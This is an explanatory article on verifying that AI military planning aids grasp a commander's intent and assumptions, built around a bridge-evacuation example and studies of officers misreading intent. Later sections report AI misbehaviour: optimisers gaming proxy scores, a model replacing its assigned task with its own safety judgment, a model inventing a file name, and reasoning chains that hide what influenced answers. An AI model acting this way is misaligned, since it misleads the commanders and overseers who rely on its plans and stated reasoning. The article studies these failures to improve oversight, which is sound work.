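# Checking that an AI planning aid has understood a commander's intent and assumptions

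## What must a planning aid understand before it can plan?

A military planning aid is software that proposes or completes plans for a human staff, which still makes the decision. Early aids applied rules that experts had written. Newer ones include large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can turn a written order into a draft plan in seconds. Officers call each candidate plan a course of action (COA). A commander who receives one needs to know whether it would work and whether it is a plan for what he or she wanted done.

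An aid can produce a workable plan for a purpose the commander never had, or one that depends on a condition nobody wrote down. Either is a misreading, which is a difference between what the commander meant and the goal, limits or assumptions the aid planned for. To spot a misreading, a staff has to know what the aid should have understood, and military doctrine defines this fairly exactly.

It is hard to tell from outside how far armed forces already rely on planning aids. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, write that several countries are developing systems to automate course of action (COA) planning, but that secrecy makes the maturity of these systems difficult to assess. The publicly known uses are in tasks related to planning. Park and colleagues report that the US military's intelligence platform, the Maven Smart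 System, has incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude to analyse intelligence and rank potential targets. In June 2026 Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on software agents meant to generate target options, and on persistent concerns about how to govern them. A target option is only part of a COA, and the article's title describes only what the tool aims to do. There is still little public evidence that staffs use AI to draft whole tactical plans in live operations.

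### From the mission to the order

Armies plan by a set procedure, and the procedure determines what an aid has to work from. The US Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes the American version, the military decision-making process, in seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission. The staff learns of a new task from the headquarters above, gathers maps and documents, and works out how much time it has.
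2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the order requires, what limits apply, and what it knows and has to assume. The commander approves a mission statement and issues an intent.
3. COA development. The staff drafts one or more plans.
4. COA analysis. The staff plays each plan through against the enemy's possible moves, in conversation or in a computer simulation.
5. COA comparison. The staff rates the plans against criteria that it chose earlier.
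6. COA approval. The commander picks one.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the plan up and sends it to the units that will carry it out.

NATO has its own equivalents. Units up to corps level plan with a publication called APP-28, and the higher land commands typically use a different one, according to *Tactical Planning Process*, a chapter from the alliance's centre for civil-military cooperation (CIMIC-COE).

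Time pressure explains much of the appeal of a planning aid. The US Army reserves at least two-thirds of the available time for subordinate units to make their own plans. A battalion that gets its order nine hours before it must act therefore has three hours for staff planning. Under the Army's rule of thumb, half of that, ninety minutes, goes to everything up to and including course of action (COA) development.

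Officers can bring in a planning aid at step 3, giving it a mission analysis they have already finished, or at step 2, where it reads the order itself. Park and colleagues favor the second option. They treat automated COA planning as automation of the whole planning phase, and in their design a language model interprets the operational plan during mission analysis. This saves more time, but it takes the job of reading the order away from people, who know when they are confused. The Army instructs a commander who finds an order unclear to seek clarification from the higher headquarters at once, but software may choose one interpretation and continue.

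Human mission analysis can also be flawed. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) introduced an Army handbook meant to reverse bad planning trends the Army had observed in its training exercises. An aid that enters at step 3 may faithfully plan from a poor analysis.

### What an order contains

Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, to secure a bridge so that 600 evacuees can cross by 06:00.

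A mission statement has five elements: who, what, when, where and why. In the bridge order, the who is the battalion, the what is "secure", the when is 06:00, the where is the bridge and the why is the evacuees' crossing. The US Army considers the who, when and where straightforward, but warns that the what and the why are harder to write and can confuse subordinates. One of its sample missions resembles the bridge order, with a brigade securing a route "to enable the movement of humanitarian assistance materials".

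The "what" is always a task, and the verbs that name tasks have doctrinal meanings that differ from their dictionary meanings. Securing something means "preventing a unit, facility, or geographical location from being damaged or destroyed" by enemy action. This definition doesn't require that anyone be able to use the place. The Army seems aware of the general difficulty, since it notes that a task describing only what friendly forces do rarely makes a mission clear enough without a purpose.

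Doctrine also changes, so definitions loaded into software can go out of date. The Army took this wording from a 2013 manual that the US Army's *Tactics* (2023) has since superseded, and *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) replaced the older planning chapters on which the staff guide draws. If a definition changes between editions, an aid that holds the old one can misread a commander who uses the new one, even if its reasoning is sound.

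"Secure the bridge" is a specified task, meaning one that the higher headquarters explicitly assigned. An implied task is one that the order does not state but the unit must perform to accomplish a specified task or the mission. For the bridge, implied tasks would include searching the span for explosives, marshalling 600 people at the near end, carrying those who cannot walk, and keeping a lane open. Nobody writes "keep the bridge open" in such an order, because a human reader would assume it. The staff picks the essential tasks from both lists, meaning those the unit must execute to accomplish the mission, and puts them in the mission statement.

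A constraint is a restriction from a higher command that either dictates or forbids an action. Rules of engagement are constraints, and so are physical limits. The Army's example of a physical limit is the number of vehicles that can cross a bridge in a given time.

A planning aid must also understand what the staff takes to be true. The US Army defines a fact as a statement that is true or thought to be true at the time, so a fact can turn out to be false. An assumption is something the staff accepts as true without proof so that planning can continue. Under the definition in Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, it may concern friendly forces, the enemy or the environment. For the Army, a good assumption must be likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue. Leaders treat an assumption that meets both conditions as a fact while they keep trying to confirm it.

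Big assumptions contain smaller ones. In an Army example, a division commander assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. This depends on the unit's preparation, loading and travel time, working ports and airfields, the weather, and enemy interference. A commander who has accepted the 30-day figure may not have noticed the smaller assumptions that come with it.

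Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and end state, which is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. It is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The US Army expects the statement to be three to five sentences long, to name the key tasks as well as the purpose and end state, and to be clear to leaders two levels down. It should explain a broader purpose than the mission statement does. For the bridge, the commander might write that the brigade is emptying a town before the fighting reaches it, and that no civilians should remain on the near bank by morning.

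The emphasis on purpose comes from mission command, an approach in which commanders explain what they want and leave subordinates some freedom in how to achieve it. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, call the publication that sets out this approach the Army's capstone on the subject. Purpose matters in practice because, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent*, it keeps guiding action during execution, while what is done and how may change with the situation.

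An example from the US Army's guide shows how a commander's intent can change what a force should do. A force is heading for an objective when the enemy there suddenly leaves. The force should follow the enemy if the commander cared about the enemy, but go on to the objective if the commander cared about the ground. The task could be the same in either case, so the force needs to know the intent to choose correctly.

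### A plan that satisfies the word

In the bridge example, an aid given the order proposes to close the bridge to everyone, including the battalion's own troops, and to put guards on both banks. One company is to reach the far bank by crossing at a ford 3 km north. The plan depends on that ford being passable, but the draft does not list this as an assumption.

This is a good plan by the doctrinal definition of "secure". No cars may enter the bridge, so a car bomb can't get onto it, and there is no crowd for a saboteur to hide in. If all goes well, the bridge will be undamaged at 06:00 and the battalion will have accomplished its specified task, but 600 people will still be on the wrong side of the river.

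Sending the evacuees to the ford too would not rescue the plan. The brigade commander named the bridge, and nobody has planned for 600 people, some of them old or very young, to walk 3 km and wade a river in the dark.

A human officer would be unlikely to make this exact mistake, and a current language model might well avoid it too, because the purpose is in the same sentence of the order as the task. The example is obvious so that its parts are easy to see. In a real order, the purpose may be in an annex or in an intent statement written by a headquarters two levels up, and the plan that defeats that purpose may be forty pages long.

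### Where an aid holds its goal

Park and colleagues sort decision-support systems into rule-based models, end-to-end models that learn a direct path from raw data to output, and a broad class of AI-based models that includes language models. The classes overlap because two of them include reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. For finding a misreading, it is more useful to divide aids by where they store the goal.

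A rule-based or symbolic planner holds it in a formal model. An engineer describes the world as a list of statements that are true or false, describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it, and writes the goal as the statements that must hold at the end. The software then searches for a sequence of actions that gets there. Suppose the goal for the bridge reads:

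- the bridge is intact at 06:00
- the battalion holds both banks at 06:00

Closing the bridge is a correct solution to this problem. The goal lacks a third line stating that the evacuees are on the far bank at 06:00. Park and colleagues consider rule-based systems highly interpretable, and that helps here because a staff officer can read the goal and notice the gap, although the officer has to look for something that isn't written there.

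An optimiser trained in simulation holds its goal in a score. It tries many plans against a simulated battle and keeps what scores well. Let *B* be 1 if the bridge is standing at 06:00 and 0 if it is not, let *E* be the number of evacuees across, and let *w* be the weight the designers put on each evacuee:

score = 100*B* + *wE*

Suppose a closed bridge survives the night 98% of the time and an open one 90% of the time, and that all 600 people get across if the bridge is open. The closed bridge scores 98 on average and the open bridge scores 90 + 600*w*. The optimiser will open the bridge only if 600*w* is more than 8, so *w* must be above roughly 0.013. With *w* at 0.01, the open bridge scores 96, so the optimiser closes it. This case is worse than the missing line because the designers can point to the evacuees in the score, yet the plan still leaves them behind because *w* is slightly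 too small.

A language model's goal comes from the order, the staff's instructions and the meaning its training has attached to words like "secure". Staff can read the order and instructions but not that learned meaning, and there is no goal line or weight to inspect. But the model can take in the purpose clause, intent statement and annexes as written, without an engineer deciding in advance which parts to encode. It is the only one of these aids that could infer "keep a lane open" from an order that never mentions a lane.

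Real systems will probably combine these approaches. Park and colleagues propose an architecture that joins rule-based reasoning, end-to-end learning and newer AI methods. A language model might read the order and then write the goal for a symbolic planner, or set the weights for an optimiser. The model can omit the evacuees when it reads the order or when it translates the order into a goal or weights, and a rigorous planner at the end of the chain will not restore them.

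### Three failures and two kinds of check

The closed-bridge plan has two separate things wrong with it, and a third is easy to imagine.

- The aid planned for the wrong goal. It protected the bridge when the commander wanted people on the other side of it. Better information about the ford would not help.
- The aid relied on a wrong or unstated assumption. If the river is high, the company never reaches the far bank, and the plan fails even at protecting the bridge. Correcting the goal leaves this problem in place: an aid that reopens the bridge to evacuees may still send the company to the ford.
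- The aid made a poor plan for the right goal. Suppose it understands that the evacuees must cross, and routes them through a single search point that passes two people a minute, starting at 02:00. Six hundred people take five hours. The last of them crosses at 07:00, an hour late.

An assumption can be faulty because it is wrong or because it is unstated. The US Army warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that proves wrong. This seems right, because nobody prepares for the failure of something they don't know they are relying on. If the aid states that a ford is passable, somebody can send a patrol to check or prepare an alternative, even if the statement is false. A plan that relies on the ford without saying so works by luck if the ford happens to be passable.

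Catching these failures takes both verification, which checks that the plan works for the problem as the aid has stated it, and validation, which checks that the plan solves the problem the commander meant. Verification finds the slow search point, because anyone with the crossing rate and the start time can do the sum without knowing what the commander intended. It misses the closed bridge, because the plan does solve the stated problem, "keep this bridge from damage until 06:00", and more careful verification would only make people more confident in the plan.

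The ford does not fit neatly into either category. If the aid's statement of the problem includes a passable ford, verification will take the ford as given. A patrol can check whether the river is low enough, but not whether the commander would accept a plan that depends on an unscouted ford. The commander may also have assumed that the ford was passable, in which case the plan can still fail even though the aid understood the commander correctly.

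Army doctrine doesn't use this pair of terms for COAs, but it has something close. Before a COA goes forward, the staff checks whether it is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable from the other options, and complete. A COA is feasible if the unit can carry it out with the resources available, which covers most of what viability means (whether the forces, time and conditions allow the plan). It is suitable if it solves the problem legally and ethically. Suitability is the validation question, and a staff that checks it honestly will reject the closed-bridge plan.

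What the suitability test checks depends on who wrote the statement of "the problem." The staff writes this statement during mission analysis, and the Army observes that the way a staff formulates a problem leads to particular solutions. If officers wrote the statement and the commander approved it, the test compares the aid's plan with a statement the aid did not write. If the aid wrote it and a busy commander signed it, the test compares the plan with the aid's own reading of the problem. The plan will then look suitable, but the staff will only have verified that it matches that reading.

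COA comparison has a similar weakness. The Army's sample criteria are the number of casualties, the hours before the enemy reaches a given line, and the number of changes to the unit's organisation. Closing the bridge would probably do well on all three, because it exposes few people, makes the crossing hard for the enemy to use, and needs only a simple arrangement of troops. But none of the criteria counts evacuees. Staffs can choose better criteria, and the Army recommends starting from the problem statement, so it again matters who wrote that statement.

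Validation therefore needs an independent record of what the commander meant. The intent statement is the obvious candidate, but the Marine Corps Association notes that the commander does not always write it. The US Army says that commanders at brigade and below usually write their own, and that at higher levels the staff may draft one for the commander to approve or edit. Staff working late at night could easily ask a language-model aid to draft it, but they would then be checking the aid's plan against its own account of what the commander wanted.

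## How often do human subordinates misread a commander's intent?

Asking a commander what they meant gives an independent record of their intent, and researchers have used such records to test subordinates. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, described unexpected events to four US Army battalion commanders and asked how they expected their company commanders to respond. They then presented the same events to the company commanders. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their expectations about half the time. The researchers used a stricter standard and counted a match about a third of the time.

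### Two situation reports

The units were two armor battalions, a mechanized infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron. Each received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The battalion commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including an intent statement. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to turn that into company orders, which they presented to the battalion commander in a backbrief, where a subordinate explains how he or she understands the mission and plans to carry it out. The company commanders thought they were practicing writing orders and did not know the study was about intent.

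An investigator read both sets of orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, the company finished its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The investigator wrote both so that the intent statement still contained enough information to guide a response.

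This method, a situation report probe, presents an unexpected event and compares the subordinate's response with the one the commander expected. It works because both reports describe events that the written plan doesn't cover. When events follow the plan, an officer can carry out every task without understanding its purpose.

Suppose that in the bridge example all 600 evacuees have crossed by 03:00, and then another 80 civilians walk out of the town. The battalion has done what it was ordered to do. But the commander wanted no civilians left on the near bank by morning, so an officer who understood the intent would keep the crossing open.

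The battalion commanders gave their expected responses before they saw anyone else's. The company commanders then thought aloud on video as they worked out what to do. The battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched what they had expected, and former battalion commanders watched as neutral observers.

### Seventeen, fourteen or eleven matches

The 16 company commanders had two reports each, making 32 episodes, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of these as matches. Shattuck and Woods excluded six of the 17. In three, the company commander chose to stay in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because the company commander had misinterpreted the information. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right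 lines".

| What counts as a match | Matches out of 32 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the battalion commanders accepted | 17 | 53% | 36–69% |
| The same, minus three coincidences | 14 | 44% | 28–61% |
| The same, minus three that differed in substance | 11 | 34% | 20–52% |

The intervals, calculated here by Wilson's method, are too narrow because they assume 32 independent episodes. Each officer responded twice, and all eight episodes in a battalion depend on one intent statement and one commander's judgment, so a badly written statement could affect all eight. The usual correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With *m* at 8 and *ρ* at 0.2, the 32 episodes count as about 13 independent ones, and the interval around 34% widens to roughly 15–61%. The value of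 *ρ* is a guess, because Shattuck and Woods give only totals. Misreading was clearly common in these four battalions, but the data don't establish that officers in general misread intent a third of the time.

The scoring may also have been too strict. In a review of such studies in the edited collection *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), the Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart points out that the battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a response matched the action they expected, when an intent may allow several actions. If a response only had to fit the intent, the three "right lines" responses might count as matches, and so might some of the 15 that the battalion commanders rejected. For validation, 14 looks like a fairer count than 11, because a commander can reasonably accept a different plan that serves the same purpose. The coincidences should still be left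 out, since those officers misread the situation.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The three coincidences make up more than a sixth of the responses that the battalion commanders accepted. A commander who saw only the decision in one of these cases would have had no reason to doubt it. In the bridge example, the equivalent would be an officer who keeps the crossing open at 03:00 because he misread the report and believes that some of the original 600 are still waiting. His decision is correct until somebody tells him the real number and he closes the bridge.

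Shattuck and Woods could catch these cases because they had the officers' reasoning on tape. Stewart adds that, conversely, an officer who can't produce a suitable plan may still have fully understood the intent. The quality of a response is therefore some evidence of whether an officer understood the intent, but it is not conclusive.

The mismatches remained even though all sixteen company commanders had briefed their plans back before the situation reports arrived. The backbriefs may have removed other misunderstandings, but nobody knows how many, because the study had no group without a backbrief. Still, a commander can hear a plan, be satisfied with it, and have a subordinate who will do something the commander didn't intend once the plan fails.

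The likely reason is that a backbrief covers the situation everyone expects. Shattuck and Woods observe that a subordinate often has to interpret a commander's intent some time after the commander communicates it, and in a different context. They suggest checking understanding by applying the intent to hypothetical situations. In practice, the commander would add a few questions to the backbrief, such as what the company will do if the ford is too deep.

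A battalion can also run the whole probe itself with a video camera. Its executive officer writes three to five situation reports and films the commander reasoning aloud about what each subordinate should do. The subordinates then reason through the same reports on film, and everyone watches the recordings together. The executive officer looks for differences in reasoning even where the chosen actions match, which would show where they agreed only by coincidence.

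### What the officers did differently

The company commanders who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and they recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before acting.

Those who failed generally did not refer to the intent statement at all. Their other mistakes varied:

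- One commander decided to move his company when there was no time to do so. The enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way.
- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some had been told the status of enemy units and did not take it into account.
- Some stuck to their assigned task after a major event next to them had put the larger objective at risk.

Several of these are failures of tactics or nerve and are hard to call misreadings of intent. An officer who knows exactly what the commander wants can still get a march time wrong. The 34% therefore includes both misunderstanding and bad planning, and the situation report probe cannot separate the two without the recordings.

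In some cases battalion and company commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term meant, even though they had trained in the same army and were working from the same doctrine. If they define "delay" differently, the subordinate can follow the order as he understands it and do the wrong thing. This is the same problem as with "secure" at the bridge.

The data show no link between the company commanders' success and the time they had served under their commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months. With only sixteen officers, however, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

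### What commanders write down

Some of the misreading comes from the intent statements themselves. Gary Klein, a researcher who studies how experts make decisions, collected 97 of them and found that they ranged from 21 to 484 words, although they were supposed to be concise under the doctrine of the time.

The content of an intent statement matters more than its length. One brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center in California took pride in his intent statements, but most of one statement described method, including which hill one unit would secure, which corridor it would block, and how another would fix and destroy the enemy's advance guard. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify a mission at a later briefing, the brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, told him to take care of one thing, because otherwise the main task force would not get through. That offhand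 remark was arguably the better intent statement, since it gave the battalion commander a purpose he could still pursue if the method failed.

Shattuck and Woods saw the same habit in their battalions, where the method sections were often very specific. A detailed method lays out a path from the start of the operation to its end, which helps with obstacles the planners foresaw. When an unforeseen obstacle blocks that path, the subordinate needs to know which outcomes are acceptable. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, describes the choice as one between "problem bounding" and "problem solving". The Center for Army Lessons Learned relays a related complaint from observers at an Army training center, who often saw higher headquarters issue lengthy intents about matters beyond a company's scope. Company commanders who tried to mirror those intents wrote lengthy statements too.

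Commanders also seldom write down the outcomes they don't want, which Klein calls anti-goals. According to Stewart's review in Stouffer and Farley, Klein found anti-goals in only five of 35 US Army intent statements. Officers don't seem to mind the omission, as those in an Australian survey rated anti-goals the least important of eight features of an intent statement. Yet the anti-goal "do not leave evacuees on the near bank" would have ruled out the closed-bridge plan.

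### What commanders leave unsaid

Pigeau and McCann (2006), Canadian defence researchers, explain in *The Operational Art* why so much is missing. They define intent as an aim together with all of its connotations. Explicit intent is the stated objective and any elaboration the commander gives. Implicit intent is what the commander leaves unsaid to save time and assumes that subordinates understand. At the bridge, the explicit intent is "secure it by 06:00 so that 600 people can cross", and the implicit intent includes not pushing the old and sick across at gunpoint to meet the deadline.

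No commander could make all of this explicit. Pigeau and McCann note that unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones, so listing what not to do takes a very long time. Commanders rely instead on what subordinates have absorbed from the law, their profession and working together. Pigeau and McCann argue that subordinates can fill the gaps correctly only if they share the commander's knowledge, reason about as well as the commander does, and are similarly committed to the mission. Complete agreement is probably impossible, since everyone in the unit would have to be identical to the commander.

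Commanders must therefore judge how much to spell out from what they think their subordinates understand, and they may become confident too soon. Pigeau and McCann describe interviews in which Peder Beausang asked 24 senior Canadian and Swedish commanders to graph the effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most showed a great deal of effort for the first four to six months and much less toward the end. Pigeau and McCann hypothesize that the commanders had come to trust their subordinates' interpretation. That trust may have been justified, but the graphs record only the commanders' effort, and nobody tested the subordinates' understanding.

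In tests of larger groups, people have done better than chance but well short of perfectly. In a multinational planning exercise analyzed in Farrell's *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*, staff marked statements about the commander's intent as true or false, and 70% of their answers were correct. This is far higher than 34%, but recognizing a true statement is easier than working out what to do, and guessing would get about half the answers right if true and false statements were equally common. The general view in the exercise was also that the statements didn't test implicit intent enough.

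Andrew Leggatt's separate analysis of the same exercise found that staff in non-English-speaking countries scored lower but were just as confident. The teams closest to the commander in the organization did better than the others because they were better at spotting false statements. Stewart suggests this may reflect a better grasp of implicit intent, because orders concentrate on what the commander wants and leave readers to infer what he or she doesn't want.

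Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, gave similar statements to American and Singaporean teams. Stewart reports that teams with a sophisticated set of command tools were worse at telling true statements from false ones than teams with basic tools, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Talking through hypothetical cases looks more promising. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a pocket card that helps a company commander do this. The leader describes a scenario, asks "what if" questions, and discusses each answer and the reasoning behind it. In the trial, 166 soldiers in 49 teams spent 45 to 75 minutes on one tactical and one social scenario. Afterwards, subordinates' responses on a questionnaire were significantly closer to their leader's,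 and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. There was no comparison group, so any hour of conversation might have helped as much. Some teams consisted of captains on a course, whom the researchers had grouped at random under a randomly chosen "commander", and near-strangers have a lot of room for easy improvement. The questionnaire also did not test what anyone would do when a plan broke down. A situation report probe before and after the training would have been a better test.

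### From officers to machines

These results make it hard to justify requiring perfect understanding from a planning aid, since commanders already work with subordinates who fall well short of it. They should also lower confidence in human review. The staff officer who approves an aid's plan may have misread the intent too, and if the aid made the same mistake, the plan will look right to the officer.

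These results don't give an error rate for machines. No aid was tested, and the company commanders were adapting orders in the middle of a simulated battle, whereas an aid usually drafts a plan before the operation begins. The causes of error probably differ too. The unsuccessful officers tended to neglect the intent statement. A language model will have the statement in its input, but may still give it too little weight. It also hasn't spent months working for the commander, so it has less to go on for implicit intent. If a brigade gives the same aid to all four of its battalions, they may all get the same mistake, whereas the sixteen officers could each make a different one.

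A fair comparison would give officers and an aid the same orders and situation reports. Each commander would record a range of acceptable responses beforehand, so that a sound but unexpected plan could pass. Judges would score the responses without knowing who or what produced them. The experiment would need many more than four commanders, because adding company commanders under the same four would do little to narrow the interval.

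## Why can an AI planner's misreading go unnoticed?

Shattuck and Woods caught officers who had made the right decision for the wrong reason because they had recordings of the officers thinking aloud. Many current language models similarly write out their reasoning before they answer, and they will add a rationale to a plan on request. Reading that text won't catch every misreading, because some get into a plan without any written reasoning, and models often leave out things that influenced them.

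### Gaps and defaults

When an order leaves a gap, a language model may fill it with the most common assumption instead of asking. If most of its training text describes securing bridges with barriers and closures, the model may assume that securing a bridge means closing it, and the plan won't show that this was a choice.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behavior in language models and investigates the cause by editing the prompt and running it again. In one case, a user asked a model to convert code to MATLAB, an engineering language, and the model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The same thing happened with other MATLAB prompts but never with two other languages, so the likely cause was a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB. In another case, a model made up a file name when the file it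 needed was missing. Its instructions included a line requiring the answer with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show that default-filling happens but not how often. The second example is a warning for anyone designing a planning aid, because a staff that makes the aid fill in a fixed template with no space for questions may be giving it much the same instruction.

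### A score in place of the purpose

Designers give an optimiser or a symbolic planner a proxy goal, something measurable that usually rises and falls with the purpose. In the earlier example, the closed bridge scored best because the weight on evacuees was slightly too small, but a proxy can fail even when the weights are right.

Suppose the designers count evacuees as "across" once they pass the search point at the near end of the bridge, because soldiers keep a tally there. In most plans, people who pass the search point go on to cross, so the tally is a good measure of how many get across. But an optimiser comparing thousands of plans may find one that hurries everyone through the search by 05:30 and leaves them packed on the bridge. That plan would still get full marks, because the score doesn't depend on whether people clear the far end.

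The problem grows as the aid searches more plans. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, error then accounts for half of a plan's lead over the mean score. If the aid picks the best-scoring of 10 plans, the score overstates the plan's value by about 1.1 standard deviations of the error. With 1,000 plans, it overstates it by about 2.3. The chosen plan's true value also rises with a larger search, so this is no reason to search less, but a commander shouldn't take an outstanding score at face value. Unlike the random errors in this model, the errors of a badly chosen proxy favor the same kind of plan every time.

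Language models can also replace one goal with another and give plausible reasons for doing so. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models whose task was to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains on one set of sources, the model replaced this task with a safety evaluation and justified abandoning it, for instance by labelling the source misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of its chains.

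A planning aid could do the same at the bridge. It might reason that civilians would be exposed on an open span at night, close the bridge to protect them, and justify this in a responsible-sounding paragraph. An officer who read only that paragraph would probably approve. To notice the swap, the officer would have to compare the order with the plan and see that the commander had asked for the crossing.

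### What the model leaves out

The unscouted ford can also get into the plan through the aid's terrain data. Suppose the data lists each ford's width and bank slope but not its water level, so every ford is treated as passable. An officer who plans to use a ford has at least had the chance to think about the river. The aid has no way to represent a ford that is too deep, so it can't list passability as an assumption or put a probability on it. Running the simulation a thousand times won't help, because the ford is passable in every run.

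To find such a gap, staff need knowledge that isn't in the planner's model, and it usually comes from someone who knows the river. A language model might also raise the question, since its training data will have included text about floods. But if its role is to pass the problem to a symbolic planner whose terrain data omits water level, that information may never reach the plan.

### The same confident prose

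The commander might receive a draft that reads: "Closing the bridge to all traffic denies the enemy an opportunity to damage it. One company crosses at the northern ford and holds the far bank." The draft is clear and in roughly the right style, but its guesses are in the same tone as the parts that came straight from the order. It doesn't show that closing the bridge was a default, that the score undercounted evacuees, or that the terrain data had no water level.

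A human draft is often vague where the planner hadn't thought something through, and experienced readers learn to check those passages. Language models tend to write smoothly throughout, even where they have misread the commander's intent. Readers also tend to accept a machine's output, which makes a misreading easier to miss.

Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot about what such models could do for armed forces. Its first answer confidently stated that they could produce realistic reactions for wargames. Copilot mentioned only after further questioning that they also produce incorrect information and have difficulty with complex scenarios. When the researchers repeated one conversation on another day, some of the suggestions had changed for no apparent reason. Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very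 old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models. But its first answer left out caveats that it could supply when pressed, and a busy staff may read only that answer.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

Developers often treat a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before answering, as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 did so.

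Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training against a score led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This matters for planning aids because a vendor may well train one against a simulator's score.

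Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions, for 41,832 runs in all, and found 10,276 answers that a written hint had changed. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models weren't reliably better. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint appealed to | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
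|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader expected | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key someone had accessed without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two least acknowledged hints are the ones most like what a planning staff would supply, since an aid's input may well include its own previous draft and a senior officer's opinion. If a colonel has remarked that the northern ford is always fine, the aid may rely on that remark without mentioning it.

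The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The tests also used exam questions with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints, but tactical plans differ greatly from benchmark questions.

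Young also counted hint-related keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Keyword counts are crude, and final answers are supposed to be shorter, but a staff that sees only the finished plan may be missing most of the model's disclosures.

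### Which steps matter

Even a complete chain of thought can be hard to use. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's solution to a math problem contributed to its answer. They cut the solution off at each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the same answer. If *V* is the chance of that answer before a step and *Q* is the chance after it, the step's importance is

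*A* = *Q* − *V*

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two passages look about equally important, but the first changed nothing, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 0.52 to 0.94, so *A* was 0.42. AI judges that read the solutions picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. An officer who skims a rationale to find the decisive step may not do any better, although no officers were tested.

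With its thinking mode on, one small model was likely to get the right answer from the first step onward in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. The later steps in these responses mostly lead to an answer the model would probably have given anyway.

How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by small models, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school math, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. On easy problems, the written steps mostly did not affect the model's answer.

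Drafting a battle plan is presumably harder than arithmetic, so an aid's written steps probably constrain its answer more. This makes the steps more worth reading, but a false one, such as "the ford is passable", could also carry through to the final plan. Jia and Mu note that they measured whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

### When training penalises the reasoning

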